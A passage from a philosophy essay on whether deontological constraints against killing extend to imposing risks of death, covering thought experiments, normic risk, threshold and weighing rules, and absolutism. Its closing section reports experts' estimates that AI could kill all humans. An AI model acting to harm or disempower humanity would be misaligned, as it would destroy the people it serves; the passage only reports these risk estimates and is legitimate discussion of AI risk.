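Steuwer denies this. He compares the bomber to a woman who has stabbed someone and is wondering whether to give first aid before the victim bleeds to death. If she does nothing, the stabbing will turn out to have been a killing, but her choice now is between helping and letting her victim die. Likewise, the bomber's choice now is between killing one person and letting five die. The bomber owes the five more than a stranger would, because she put them in danger. But special obligations don't override other people's claims, just as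 the administrator of a waiting list for kidneys may not move his partner to the top.

Kamm's other argument compares people with paintings. Suppose your bomb is about to destroy five Magrittes, and you can shield them only by sacrificing an equally great Monet. That seems fine. If the rule against killing were only about the agent and his acts, we would expect the same answer for people, so Kamm concludes that the victim makes the difference. Steuwer answers that nobody owes anything to a painting, so a painting can have no complaint. This is a decent answer, but it concedes part of Kamm's point, because being someone to whom others can owe things is a fact about the victim. Steuwer avoids only the further claim that the victim has a status that forbids trade-offs.

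Another worry is that the agent-focused rationale is self-indulgent. Nagel himself asked what entitles a man to put the purity of his soul above the lives of many others. Steuwer agrees that it would be self-indulgent to refuse to kill just to keep one's hands clean. He thinks his own view is different because it depends on what the victim could say. For example, it wouldn't forbid killing a person who wants to die, whereas a rule about clean hands would. An appeal to clean hands wouldn't help Dana much anyway, because Owen has a 99.9 percent chance of not killing her.

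### Does the victim care?

In *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, Carlsmith raises a more basic objection. Maria will die unless she reaches a hospital soon. In one case, she passes Wilfred, who is lying hurt by the road and will die without her help. In the other, Wilfred is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and she can get across only by running him over. Most of us think she may leave him by the road in the first case but may not run him over in the second.

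Suppose Maria sees Wilfred from far away and can't tell which case she is in. If he is on the bridge, she has to give up her life. But Wilfred would lose the same thing in either case. Carlsmith adds that if an avalanche were going to kill Wilfred, it would be silly to spend money making sure that a bystander had merely failed to stop it, and had not caused it, when the money could go to Wilfred's children. If the difference between killing and letting die is worth nothing to Wilfred, it is puzzling that Maria has to die for it.

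Carlsmith thinks it would be circular to reply that Wilfred has reason to care about not being wronged, since we are trying to explain why running him over wrongs him when leaving him by the road does not. He also doubts that the difference protects an interest of Maria's, because she would hardly value that interest more than her life. He suspects that appeals to the relation between the two, like Steuwer's, will turn out to be circular as well, though he says he has thought more about the view that we simply have stronger claims against being harmed than to be saved. He thinks the objection also applies to the distinction between intended and merely foreseen harms, which Nagel relies on.

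Steuwer could answer that people's claims often depend on more than what they lose. I lose the same amount whether the wind blows away my fifty pounds or a thief takes it, but only the thief owes me anything. Carlsmith can accept this, because everybody benefits from rules about property, and he doesn't object to justifying moral distinctions by the benefits of observing them. He objects only to treating such distinctions as important in themselves, so the example doesn't refute him. But he grants that a view that treats them this way will probably fit our moral intuitions best, so his objection gives us a reason to distrust the agent-focused rationale without proving that it fails.

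Risk makes the objection harder to answer. Before anything happens, Dana has reason to want her risk of death to be as low as possible, and none to care whether it comes from Owen or from a loose rock. If she had to choose, she would sensibly prefer a 1 in 1,000 risk from Owen to a 1 in 900 risk from the rock. Afterwards, if she is unhurt, she can't point to a loss that Owen caused. The agent-focused theorist has to say that it matters whether Owen or the rock endangered her, although she had no reason to care which it was and came to no harm.

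### What is left when nobody dies

If Dana survives, Owen has not killed her, and there is no harm to which he could have a special relation. But Owen has to decide before he knows whether she will survive. Steuwer holds that moral principles should guide the choice an agent faces, and that a fluke can't make an otherwise innocuous act impermissible. It seems to follow that a lucky escape can't make a wrongful act permissible either. So if Owen's relation to Dana makes it wrong to expose her to the risk, that relation must already exist when he acts.

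The wrongness of attempting to kill would explain why it is wrong to shoot at someone and miss, but Owen isn't trying to kill anyone. Neither is a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeper because he enjoys the suspense.

Owen's act might instead be wrong because he is willing to let Dana die. This is close to Lazar's idea that imposing a risk reveals how little the agent values the victim. But willingness can't be the whole explanation, because somebody who makes toast is also willing to accept a tiny risk of killing his neighbour for a trivial benefit. If playing roulette is much worse than making toast even when the risk and the benefit are the same, the difference must be in what the two people do.

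### Low-risk roulette

In low-risk roulette, A picks a revolver from a large set in which only one chamber of one gun holds a bullet, and plays roulette with it on B, who is asleep. With 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, B's risk is 1 in 600,000. With a billion, it is 1 in 6 billion, which may well be lower than the risk that A's toaster will start a fire that kills B. Smith thinks the act still has all the same marks of a rights infringement as ordinary roulette.

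McCarthy thinks that every risk infringes a right. To distinguish playing Russian roulette on someone from using a toaster, he follows Judith Jarvis Thomson's suggestion that the point of the roulette is to put the person at risk, whereas the risk from the toaster is only a foreseen side effect. This distinction fits Nagel's account well.

Smith argues that intention does not come close to explaining the difference. Suppose A's toaster is broken, and somebody offers to make him toast if he plays low-risk roulette on B. A only wants toast, but what he does is hardly better than playing for fun. In another case, A turns on his toaster solely to expose B to the tiny risk of a fire. His malice reflects badly on him, but it would be disproportionate for B to knock him out, break his fingers or even smash the toaster.

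Steuwer's correction to Nagel can deal with both cases. We have to ask whether the act has a justification that doesn't depend on the danger. Turning on a toaster has one, even if A is too malicious to care about it. But A's bargain works only because B is in danger, assuming that the other person wouldn't reward him for pulling the trigger of a gun that was certainly empty. Smith considers the reply that A uses the risk as a means, and objects that if A intends the risk when he plays roulette for toast, he must also intend it when he uses the toaster. That doesn't seem right, because A could still make his toast if we fireproofed B's house, but he would lose his bargain if we removed the bullet.

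A different example is harder to explain in terms of intention. Suppose A likes the click of a revolver's hammer. His gun, picked from the same billion, is fixed in a vice that happens to point at B's bed, and he pulls the trigger just to hear it. The click would be just as pleasant if the gun were certainly empty, so he doesn't need B to be in danger. Pulling the trigger still seems outrageous, and much worse than making toast, even if it isn't quite as bad as playing roulette for fun.

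### Risk as normality

Smith's own solution is to change what we mean by risk. We usually take the risk of an outcome to be its probability. He thinks we can also legitimately understand risk in terms of how abnormal the outcome would be, and he calls this normic risk.

An outcome is abnormal, in this sense, to the extent that it would need a special explanation. If B died because A had made toast, we would ask how that could have happened. Perhaps the wiring was faulty, and perhaps A left the house. If B died in a game of Russian roulette, his death would need no special explanation, however many revolvers there were, because the bullet had to be in one of them. Nor do we need a special explanation when a particular set of numbers wins the lottery, though each set is very unlikely to win.

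Smith makes this more precise by ranking possible worlds, or complete ways things might go, from the most normal down. The most normal worlds have rank 0, the next most normal have rank 1, and so on. The abnormality of B's death, given what A does, is

The measure is the rank of the most normal worlds in which A performs the act and B dies as a result, minus the rank of the most normal worlds in which A performs the act.

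For roulette, this number is 0, since some of the most normal worlds in which A pulls the trigger are worlds in which the chamber is loaded. So B's normic risk is as high as it can be, whatever the odds. For toast, the number is large, so the normic risk is low. Smith proposes that we have a right that others not impose a high normic risk of harm on us. A infringes this right if he plays low-risk roulette on B, but not if he makes toast. The man who likes the click also infringes it, because the right does not depend on his intention.

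Smith doesn't claim to know why we would have such a right, but his suggestion fits the agent-focused rationale. If A's toast led to B's death, faulty wiring or something else outside A's awareness and control would be part of the cause, so A would not be fully responsible. If the roulette killed B, A would be fully responsible, even if the odds had been one in six billion. Normic risk therefore shows which possible deaths the agent would be fully responsible for. That could also give Owen a reason to treat the danger to Dana differently from the danger to the five, since the deaths of the five would depend on the strangers' choices.

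Steuwer would let the government spin a wheel that picks one Californian to die. By Smith's test, the government would then impose the highest possible normic risk on all forty million residents, since no resident's death would need more explanation than any other's. Smith's assessment seems closer to the truth.

The view can also go wrong in the other direction. Smith discusses McCarthy's example of a choice between dumping a toxic chemical in a pond, where it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming one neighbour, and in a river, where it has a one in a million chance of harming each of a million people. He then supposes that high fences and penalties for trespassing keep people away from the river, so that each injury would need a special explanation, but that the probabilities stay the same. Somebody will still probably be harmed, yet Smith's right may favour the river, because dumping there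 might infringe nobody's right. Smith says that anyone who thinks the river is always worse must appeal to something besides an individual right against risk. This is true, but it means that normality can't replace probability. He leaves room for a right against each kind of high risk.

We also can't tell from Owen's numbers how high Dana's normic risk is. If his plan depends on a machine that fires at random once in every thousand uses, her death would be one of the normal outcomes. If she would die only when several reliable safety devices all failed, her death would be abnormal. Her probability of death could be 1 in 1,000 in either case.

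### Endangering as a different act

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, accepts the usual notion of probability but rejects what he calls the multiplicative model of its role in morality. On this model, we multiply the value of an outcome, or the seriousness of a wrong, by its probability. Multiplying makes sense if we want to produce as much as possible of something, but a deontologist doesn't have that aim, and it isn't clear what the product would measure for her. If lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, for example, we can't assume that a small chance of lying is proportionately less disrespectful.

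Tenenbaum thinks moral rules apply to kinds of intentional act, not to states of affairs. This view avoids the paradox of deontology in much the way Lippert-Rasmussen suggested, since a rule that forbids an act sets no goal.

We can usually do something intentionally only if we know that we can do it. If an officer orders you to run a mile in six minutes and you don't know whether you can, the sensible answer is that you will try, which is a different act. In another of Tenenbaum's examples, a man has forgotten what he promised to do for his wife, though buying yogurt is somewhat more likely than any other particular thing. He should find out if he can. If he can't, buying yogurt is his best chance of keeping the promise, but Tenenbaum denies that this obliges him to buy it. He can no longer keep the promise intentionally, though he may owe his wife an apology.

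So uncertainty doesn't give us the same act with a smaller weight. It changes which acts are available to us. Tenenbaum illustrates his view with rules of this sort:

1. One may not kill.
2. One may not endanger someone's life except to secure a very significant good.
3. One may impose trivial risks on others to secure small goods.

A farmer wants to drive his truck across farmland to sell his wheat in the next town. Going by road would take a few days. Children often run across the land, and he can't see them from his high seat, so he may not cross. The risk is higher in July, when the children are on holiday, and Tenenbaum thinks the farmer may not cross then even if he is carrying food to people in a famine and might otherwise arrive too late. But in September, during the harvest, a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away. If he is carrying famine relief then, it seems he has to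 cross, although he can't be certain that the land is empty.

Tenenbaum thinks we need only the claim that the farmer endangers the children in spring and July and doesn't in September, not a formula that trades the children's risk against the chance of saving the hungry. The boundary between endangering someone and exposing him to a trivial risk is vague, so no particular tiny drop in the risk makes the difference. If you may not shoot at an attacker because you would probably hit a passer-by, you can't make the shot permissible by aiming a millimetre to one side.

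The size of the risk does not determine whether imposing it is an act of endangering someone. Tenenbaum says he is such a bad shot that a passenger in his car may be more likely to die than a man he fires at from ten metres away, but only the shooting counts as endangering someone. He also has no idea whether taking a child white-water rafting is riskier than holding a baby out of a high window for some fresh air, but the first may be fine and the second is not.

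Smith's notion of normality can help answer the suspicion that we call an act "endangering" because we already think it is wrong. Where children often run across a field, a truck hitting one would need no special explanation. In September it would, because someone would have to explain how the child got past the rule. The same test separates shooting at a man from giving him a lift. It doesn't work everywhere, since a parent who dropped a baby from a window would have a great deal to explain, yet clearly endangered the baby.

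Tenenbaum can also address low-risk roulette. He thinks that in ordinary life we usually know that we aren't killing anyone, as when we make toast. It is much less natural to say that A knows his revolver is empty, just as people don't ordinarily claim to know before the draw that their lottery ticket will lose. If that's right, A can't describe his act as harmlessly pulling a trigger, even with a billion revolvers.

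An agent-focused rule also doesn't require us to know who the victim is. In one of Tenenbaum's cases, a virus in your car will escape if you drive to buy running shoes, and it will travel around the world until it kills the one person who is not immune at that moment. Each of seven billion people faces a tiny risk, and so has at most a small complaint beforehand. But someone is almost certain to die, and you know that you would be killing that person, so you surely may not drive.

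Repeatedly imposing a risk can amount to a different act from imposing it once. A man may take his dog to the office although an unknown colleague is allergic to dogs, because the dog would be dangerous only if it were stuck in a lift with that colleague. If he becomes the lift operator and brings the dog every day, he can no longer call the harm a tragic coincidence when the lift breaks down. Tenenbaum accepts that each trip could be permissible even if the whole series is not.

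### Is there an agent-relative rule against endangering?

The rule against endangering is agent-relative in the usual sense, because Owen would break it by endangering Dana but not by failing to stop the strangers. Tenenbaum would not call his rules agent-relative, because he uses the term for rules about which states of affairs each agent should bring about.

Even so, we can't infer that Owen must refuse, because the rule allows us to endanger people for the sake of a very significant good. Tenenbaum thinks it might allow a high-speed car chase to stop a murderer, even though the driver endangers bystanders to prevent somebody else from killing. If preventing a killing can be a very significant good, preventing five acts of endangering might be one too. So an agent-relative rule can still give way to the goods that minimisers care about. In this respect, the rule against endangering is weaker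 than the rule against killing.

We also can't establish that the rule is agent-relative just by saying that each person is responsible for his own acts, since Dougherty's formula, as Philosophy News explains, puts the same idea in agent-neutral form. Steuwer's account avoids this problem by focusing on the relation between the agent and the victim. Imagine a passer-by who could prevent Owen from exposing Dana to the risk. She would endanger no one, whatever she did. Dana and the five others could ask her only for protection, and by Steuwer's reasoning about the two trolleys, it doesn't matter who created the danger. So it seems that she should protect the five by letting Owen expose Dana, although Owen should not do it. We should expect this result if the constraint is about the agent, though some will think it absurd.

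### Intended and foreseen risks

The agent-focused rationale most clearly covers risks that the agent's plan requires. Nagel's description fits Owen well. If Dana wandered out of danger, Owen's plan would fail and he would have to put her back in danger, just as you would have to twist the child's arm harder if the first twist didn't hurt enough. He is guided by her danger, though not by her death. In the doorbell case, by contrast, you need the sleeping man to turn on his lights, but you don't need his stairs to be dangerous, and a handrail wouldn't spoil your plan.

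We have reason to be repelled by a danger of death because we have reason to be repelled by death. This is a reply to the possible objection that danger is not an evil in itself if a person who survives it has lost nothing. Our reason to be repelled presumably gets weaker as death becomes less likely, so Nagel's argument should have less force against a 1 in 1,000 risk than against a killing. It would have almost no force against roulette at one in six billion, so a defender of Nagel also needs something like Smith's normality.

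The constraint also covers risks that the agent merely foresees, but more weakly. The farmer may not cross the field in July even though he doesn't want any child to be in his path. Tenenbaum notes that a rule against killing forbids killings that we merely foresee, and the same should be true of endangering. Suppose five other trucks are about to cross five fields where children play, and the farmer can block them only by driving through a sixth field, where a child faces the same risk. The danger to that child does not help stop the trucks. This looks more like turning a trolley onto a side-track than like pushing a man off a bridge, though some people will judge the farmer more strictly because he creates a new danger instead of redirecting an old one. Steuwer deliberately leaves such cases open and confines his claim to harm that we intend or use as a means.

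The difference affects how easily other goods can justify a risk. Suppose a police officer's chase of a murderer exposes a pedestrian to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. That may well be permissible. Now suppose the officer can stop the murderer only by pushing the pedestrian into the road, so that the murderer swerves to avoid her and crashes, and that her risk is again 1 in 1,000. This is much harder to justify, though perhaps it could be justified if the murderer were about to kill someone. Owen would be using Dana's danger in the same way, and no one he would protect is in more danger than she would be.

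## Whether risk inherits the constraint on killing

Suppose the three rationales support only a constraint on killing. Then if Owen may not expose Dana to a risk, that is only because he might kill her. To apply the constraint to an act that will probably kill nobody, we need what Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, calls a moral decision rule, which determines what we may do given our options and our best understanding of the situation.

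We can reject one candidate quickly. A rule that forbids only acts that are certain to kill would almost never apply, because we are almost never certain. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, remarks that this is likely to defeat the purpose of having the constraint. That leaves three rules:

- **Zero tolerance** treats any act with a positive probability of killing someone as a killing.
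- **A threshold** treats an act as a killing only if the probability is high enough, and otherwise applies no constraint.
- **Weighing** multiplies the wrong of killing by its probability.

### One risk against many

We can compare the rules in an enlarged version of Owen's case. You can impose a risk p of death on one person and so stop m other people from each imposing the same risk p on somebody else. We need some assumptions:

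1. You may kill one person only to prevent more than 1,000 killings.
2. The risks that others impose count by expected deaths, so stopping all m of them is worth mp deaths prevented.
3. Your act is certain to stop them, and it has no other good or bad effects.
4. The probabilities are the ones your evidence supports.

The ratio of 1,000 is only an illustration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* also illustrates a non-absolute constraint with a theory that treats killing as 1,000 times worse than letting die.

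Let w(p) be the weight of your imposing a risk p, measured in deaths prevented. You may go ahead if mp > w(p), or equivalently if

m > w(p)/p.

Under zero tolerance, w(p) is 1,000 for every positive p. Under the weighing rule, it is 1,000p. Under a threshold of 0.005, it is 1,000 if p is at least 0.005. Below that, it is just p, because without a constraint, the risk you impose counts the same as anyone else's. This is how many impositions you would have to prevent:

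| Risk p | Zero tolerance | Threshold of 0.005 | Weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | more than 1,000,000 | 2 or more | more than 1,000 |
| 0.01 | more than 100,000 | more than 100,000 | more than 1,000 |
| 0.5 | more than 2,000 | more than 2,000 | more than 1,000 |
| 1 | more than 1,000 | more than 1,000 | more than 1,000 |

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tests whether a theory contains a constraint against a kind of act by asking whether it requires us to perform one act of that kind to prevent several. If it does, it fails the test. When the kind of act is imposing a risk of 0.001, zero tolerance and weighing both pass, but the threshold rule fails. It requires Owen to expose Dana because he would be preventing five impositions, and preventing two is enough to justify one.

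Weighing gives the same ratio at every level of risk because the probability p cancels out. A constraint on killing can therefore extend to risk, and resist minimising there too, without a separate wrong of endangering people. But the risk has to inherit the constraint's weight, which is 1,000 here, and not just the badness of a death.

In the other columns, the constraint is stricter at a risk of 0.01 than for a certain killing, which looks backwards. This is because these rules count your risk of 0.01 as a full killing, while we count each stranger's as a hundredth of one. If we also counted the strangers' risks in full, you would need to prevent more than 1,000 impositions at every level of risk the constraint covers. But then a hundred strangers each imposing a risk of 0.01 would count as a hundred killings, though we should expect only one death.

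### Zero tolerance and the paralysis problem

The main objection to zero tolerance is the problem of paralysis. Zero tolerance treats making toast as a killing, and the benefit of having breakfast is not worth 1,000 lives. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) quotes Kagan's remark that an agent who has to minimise her chance of killing would "stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move." Other absolute duties are even more restrictive. Huemer points out that any action might break a forgotten promise, so zero tolerance about promises forbids every action.

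A defender might limit the rule to harm that we intend. We can't be sure that our toast won't kill anybody, but perhaps we can be sure that we don't intend it to. This would fit Nagel's view that the constraint concerns what guides our actions. Huemer has two replies. The first, from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, is that we may not be certain of our own intentions, since some could be unconscious. He thinks the second is more serious. Suppose we may intentionally harm an attacker but not an innocent person, and we aren't sure whether someone is an attacker or innocent. We do intend to harm him, so we still have to decide how probable his innocence must be before harming him is forbidden, and the same three rules are available for deciding this.

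### Two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006) give the best-known objection to thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless you shoot him. You may kill a skier who is doing this deliberately, but not one who is unaware of the danger. Each skier has an independent probability p of being innocent.

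If the threshold is 0.005 and p is 0.003, you may shoot either skier. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.997² ≈ 0.006,

which is over the threshold. So you may shoot each of them but not both. We could say that you should assess each shot separately, but then suppose you have one bullet and are a good enough marksman to kill both skiers with it. The single shot carries a risk of 0.006. It is hard to believe that you may kill them with two bullets but not with one.

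Huemer prefers an example about criminal trials, because many people who believe in absolute constraints would let you shoot an innocent person who threatens others, whereas almost everybody agrees that it is wrong to punish the innocent. Suppose the threshold is 0.005, and a court convicts only when the probability of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or 1 in 200,000. That seems more than careful enough. But if the probability is close to that limit in each of a million convictions, the court will almost certainly punish an innocent person, so its policy violates the constraint even though no single verdict does.

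One response is that the risks an agent has already imposed count toward a limit on the total risk she may impose. Huemer thinks this has absurd results. A jury that once convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of being innocent might need to be 99 percent sure of guilt in its next trial, while another jury would need to be only 95 percent sure. If the risks other people impose count too, the standard of proof has to rise with every conviction anywhere.

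Thresholds also seem arbitrary. Tarsney asks why a 27 percent chance of breaking a promise should be nothing to worry about if a 28 percent chance is strictly forbidden. He does derive one threshold in a principled way. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon, but you would rather go to a match. Suppose also that keeping a promise matters more than any amount of enjoyment. If the probability that you promised is at least 0.5, then for any result, painting is at least as likely as the match to turn out that well, and for some results more likely, so going to the match would be irrational. Below 0.5, neither option is better in this sense.

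This is a good argument, but it is little help with the constraint on killing. With a threshold of 0.5, the constraint would not cover a sleeper who faces one bullet in six chambers, and Dana's risk is far below the threshold.

### Counting risks person by person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that constraints protect individual people, so we should apply the threshold to each person's risk separately. Neither skier faces more than a 0.003 chance of being wrongly killed, and the pair is not a further person who could object to a risk of 0.006. So you may shoot both, with one bullet or two. This reply applies the ex ante view of complaints to a constraint and gives the threshold rule a victim-focused rationale.

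The problem remains when one person faces several risks. In an example from Lee-Stronach's *Morality Under Risk* (2018), a patient has three life-threatening conditions, and the right drug for each depends on facts the doctor doesn't know. If each drug has a 0.002 chance of harming her, each treatment is below the threshold of 0.005, but the three together carry a risk of about 0.006, all of it to the same patient. Under the threshold, the doctor may prescribe each drug but not the whole course.

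Lee-Stronach also asks whether we owe the duty to particular people or to whoever would turn out to be the victim. The reply works only if we owe it to particular people, because otherwise the combined risk matters again.

Huemer's objection concerns numbers. Suppose the threshold is 10 percent, and a soldier in a just war can end it in any of three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it cost:

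- He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
- He can bomb a building with 500 people in it. There is a 10 percent chance that they are all innocent and a 90 percent chance that they are all combatants.
- He can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

Nobody in the ten cities faces more than a 10 percent risk, so the person-by-person rule permits the missile. The rule forbids shooting the brother, the only person in any of the examples whose risk exceeds the threshold. This seems a decisive objection to the rule as it stands. The number of people at risk has to matter somewhere, even if no group has rights of its own.

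Patrick Hawley suggested another repair, in which we rule out every option that is too likely to breach the constraint and then choose the best of the rest. Lee-Stronach replies with a case of thirty patients, each of whom is 90 percent likely to need drug A and otherwise needs drug B. The wrong drug harms the patient. The probability that all thirty need A is only about 4 percent, so giving everyone A is about 96 percent likely to harm somebody. If the limit is 95 percent, Hawley's procedure rules this out. It also rules out every other option, since giving B to any of the patients makes harm to somebody even more likely. Yet the doctor should obviously give everyone A.

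The weighing rule handles all these cases without difficulty. With our ratio of 1,000, shooting one skier has an expected wrong of 0.003 × 1,000, or 3, and saves ten lives. Shooting both has an expected wrong of 6 and saves 20 lives, however many bullets you use. Under this rule, the soldier should shoot the brother, and the doctor should prescribe drug A.

### A right against every risk

McCarthy holds that imposing any risk infringes a right, though often permissibly. His theory puts the weighing rule in terms of rights. He measures the burden on the right-holder by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a one in ten chance of a harm of ten units is as great a burden as a one in a hundred chance of a harm of a hundred units, or the certainty of a harm of one. The greater the burden, the more good it takes to justify the risk. Speeding takes more good to justify than ordinary driving,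 and in normal circumstances no amount of good justifies exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

McCarthy considers the alternative of a right against only high risks, which is a kind of threshold. He thinks the threshold is unnecessary, since the sliding scale already explains why small risks are easy to justify. It would also give the wrong result in his case of the pond and the river. Suppose a one in a hundred thousand risk of death is high and a one in a million risk is not. Then imposing the higher risk on the neighbour by the pond infringes a right, but imposing the lower risk on each of a million people along the river infringes none, although we should expect one of them to die.

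Judith Jarvis Thomson prefers a theory of rights without trivial infringements. One might worry that if every passing car infringes my rights, people will stop taking rights seriously. McCarthy replies that we probably don't take risks seriously enough, especially small ones imposed on very many people. He suspects that rights lose their force when people claim very many of them and also insist that they are absolute. He adds that the best theory of rights need not determine how we argue about them in public.

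The reply about public discussion is fair, but compensation raises a related worry. McCarthy thinks that infringing a right generally creates a duty to compensate, yet drivers owe nothing to the people they pass without hitting. His answer depends on the claim that a person who bears a risk is worse off only in prospect, which suggests that what the driver owes may also be only prospective, such as a commitment to pay if he hits somebody. This would explain why liability insurance seems an appropriate response to the risks of driving and why nobody expects payment after a safe journey.

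The more serious problem is that the sliding scale may still prohibit too much. McCarthy says it is clearly permissible to take a Sunday drive for pleasure that imposes a one in a million risk of death on Jones, who lives near the road. But if killing Jones matters as much as preventing 1,000 deaths, then a one in a million chance of killing him matters as much as a one in 1,000 chance of saving someone's life. Very few Sunday drives have benefits that large. If the ratio is large enough, the weighing rule brings back a mild version of paralysis.

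There are two plausible ways to avoid this result. First, the ratio of 1,000 may apply only to killing someone as a means. Most people would turn a trolley away from five people and towards one, so the ratio for deaths we merely foresee must be far lower. The driver only foresees the danger to Jones, and McCarthy allows that intentions can make a risk harder to justify. Second, we could assess the practice of driving instead of the single drive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Sven Ove Hansson's principle that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Jones probably gains from living in a society where people may drive. Neither reply helps Owen, who needs Dana to be in danger and isn't acting within any system that benefits her.

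### When no number of lives is enough

So far, we have assumed that preventing enough killings can justify a killing. An absolutist denies this, and the weighing rule then breaks down. If no amount of good could justify a killing, its weight seems to be infinite. Any positive fraction of an infinite weight is still infinite, so the rule again forbids even the smallest risk of killing. Barrington notes that if every act has some chance of killing someone, then every act is infinitely bad, and no act is worse than any other, not even murder.

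Huemer criticizes this structure, which he calls lexical priority. One consideration has lexical priority over another if no quantity of the second can outweigh the first. He argues that anyone who holds such a view must tolerate no risk, tolerate every risk short of certainty, or set a threshold, and that all three options are bad. He recommends instead giving the constraint a large but finite weight and multiplying that weight by the probability of killing.

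Lee-Stronach thinks that absolutists have other options. He lists conditions that a good rule should meet. It should give a verdict on every act, permit some risky acts and forbid others, treat morally equivalent acts alike, and prefer the less wrongful of two otherwise equal acts. He then proves four propositions, which say roughly this:

1. If a rule forbids acts because of their own riskiness alone, without comparing them with the alternatives, it can't treat equivalent acts alike. It has to set a cut-off, and a series of acts below the cut-off can add up to one above it.
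2. Such a rule also can't always prefer the less wrongful act. When every option is over the cut-off, it forbids them all equally.
3. A rule that maximises expected moral value can't contain an absolute constraint if the value of each good is independent of everything else about the act, because enough goods will add up to outweigh the wrong.
4. Some rules with absolute constraints do meet all the conditions.

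He describes two rules of the kind mentioned in the last proposition. One considers wrongs first and uses the good only to break ties. Someone who followed it seems likely to end up like the person huddled in the corner, since any reduction in the chance of doing wrong beats any amount of good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the rule implausibly fanatical, and adds that Lee-Stronach has elsewhere combined it with ignoring very small probabilities. Barrington objects to ignoring them. Suppose we ignore outcomes with a probability below 0.003, and Boris's missile test has a 0.004 chance of going wrong and killing 100 civilians. He may not go ahead. Doris's test is just like his, except that her missile has a 0.002 chance of hitting a building with 99 people inside and a 0.002 chance of hitting one with 101. She ignores both possibilities and fires.

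The other rule keeps the expected value calculation but caps how much good can count against a wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, saving lives can never be worth more than 100, and killing an innocent person has a value of -1,000. So you may never kill an innocent person to save others, no matter how many, but you may take up to a 10 percent risk of killing one if you save enough people.

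We can apply this to the strangers. Suppose that saving n lives is worth 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), so that the first life is worth 1 and the total never quite reaches 100. If the strangers' risks are independent, you may impose a risk p when

1 − (1 − 0.01p)^m > 10p.

At a risk of 0.001, you would have to stop at least 1,006 strangers. The minimum rises to 1,054 at 0.01 and to more than 2,500 at 0.09, and at 0.1 or above no number is enough. So for small risks, this absolutist agrees almost exactly with someone who gives the constraint finite weight.

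The difficulty is explaining why there should be a ceiling. Lee-Stronach argues that the moral value of doing good depends on not doing wrong. If you torture a child to make everyone else happy, their happiness does little or nothing to justify the torture, because of how you brought it about. This is a better account of absolutism than the claim that the child's life has infinite value, and many people already think something similar about ill-gotten gains.

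The explanation's implications for Owen are less clear. If exposing Dana to the risk is a wrong in itself, the value of protecting the five is tainted whether or not she dies. If only killing her would be a wrong, that value is tainted only in the one case in a thousand in which she dies, and otherwise counts in full. The explanation doesn't settle which of these is true, so we need an independent account of whether exposure wrongs her.

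### What the shape of the rule depends on

Zero tolerance and weighing are agent-relative at every level of risk, while a threshold view is agent-relative above the threshold and agent-neutral below it. Of the three, only weighing follows from a constraint on killing without a further claim about risk. If killing counts for 1,000 and we treat probabilities in the usual way, the ratio for risks must also be 1,000. A critic who rejects the usual treatment, as Tenenbaum does, has to say what replaces it. Tarsney objects that giving constraints finite weights and multiplying by probabilities gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. It does give up absoluteness, but it keeps the feature that made constraints puzzling, since Owen still may not impose one risk to prevent five.

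The weighing rule can still seem too strict, since protecting twenty people seemed enough to justify exposing Dana but not killing P1. To allow for this, the ratio would have to fall as the risk gets smaller. If the ratio were 1,000 × √p, for example, it would be 1,000 for a certain killing, 100 for a risk of 0.01, and about 32 for a risk of 0.001. These ratios are much closer to what people tend to think.

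Unfortunately, it brings back a version of the skier problem. A single risk of 0.01 now has a weight of 1, but ten separate risks of 0.001 to the same person have a total weight of about 0.32, although they are almost exactly as likely to kill her. An agent could make a risk three times easier to justify by dividing it into ten parts. The same happens with any ratio that falls as the risk gets smaller. Among rules of this kind, only strict proportionality makes it irrelevant how we divide up a risk, apart from the tiny chance that two of the parts would both have been fatal.

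So a defender who wants Dana's protection to be weaker than P1's has to say that dividing a risk can matter morally, and the three rationales are the natural places to look for a reason. Separateness of persons can explain why it matters whether ten risks fall on ten people or on one, but not why ten small risks to Dana should be easier to justify than one large one. An appeal to status does better, if imposing a large risk on her expresses a contempt that imposing a small one doesn't. The agent's relation to harm might also help, if running a risk repeatedly is a different act from running it once. But then the series should be harder to justify than its parts suggest, and the agent couldn't escape the constraint by dividing the risk. On both explanations, there is something wrong with endangering Dana besides the chance of killing her, and someone who thinks the rationales apply only to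 killing can't accept that. For him, the ratio is the same for Dana as for P1, and Owen may not protect twenty people, or even a thousand, by putting her in the same danger.

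## A small chance of AI catastrophe imposed on everyone

Owen would endanger one stranger. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and some of the people involved think it could kill everyone.

According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of human extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". McGreevy's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune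 (2026) only that the chance is "not zero". AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was a 5 percent chance of extinction or something like it, though the median was 10 percent for one version of the question.

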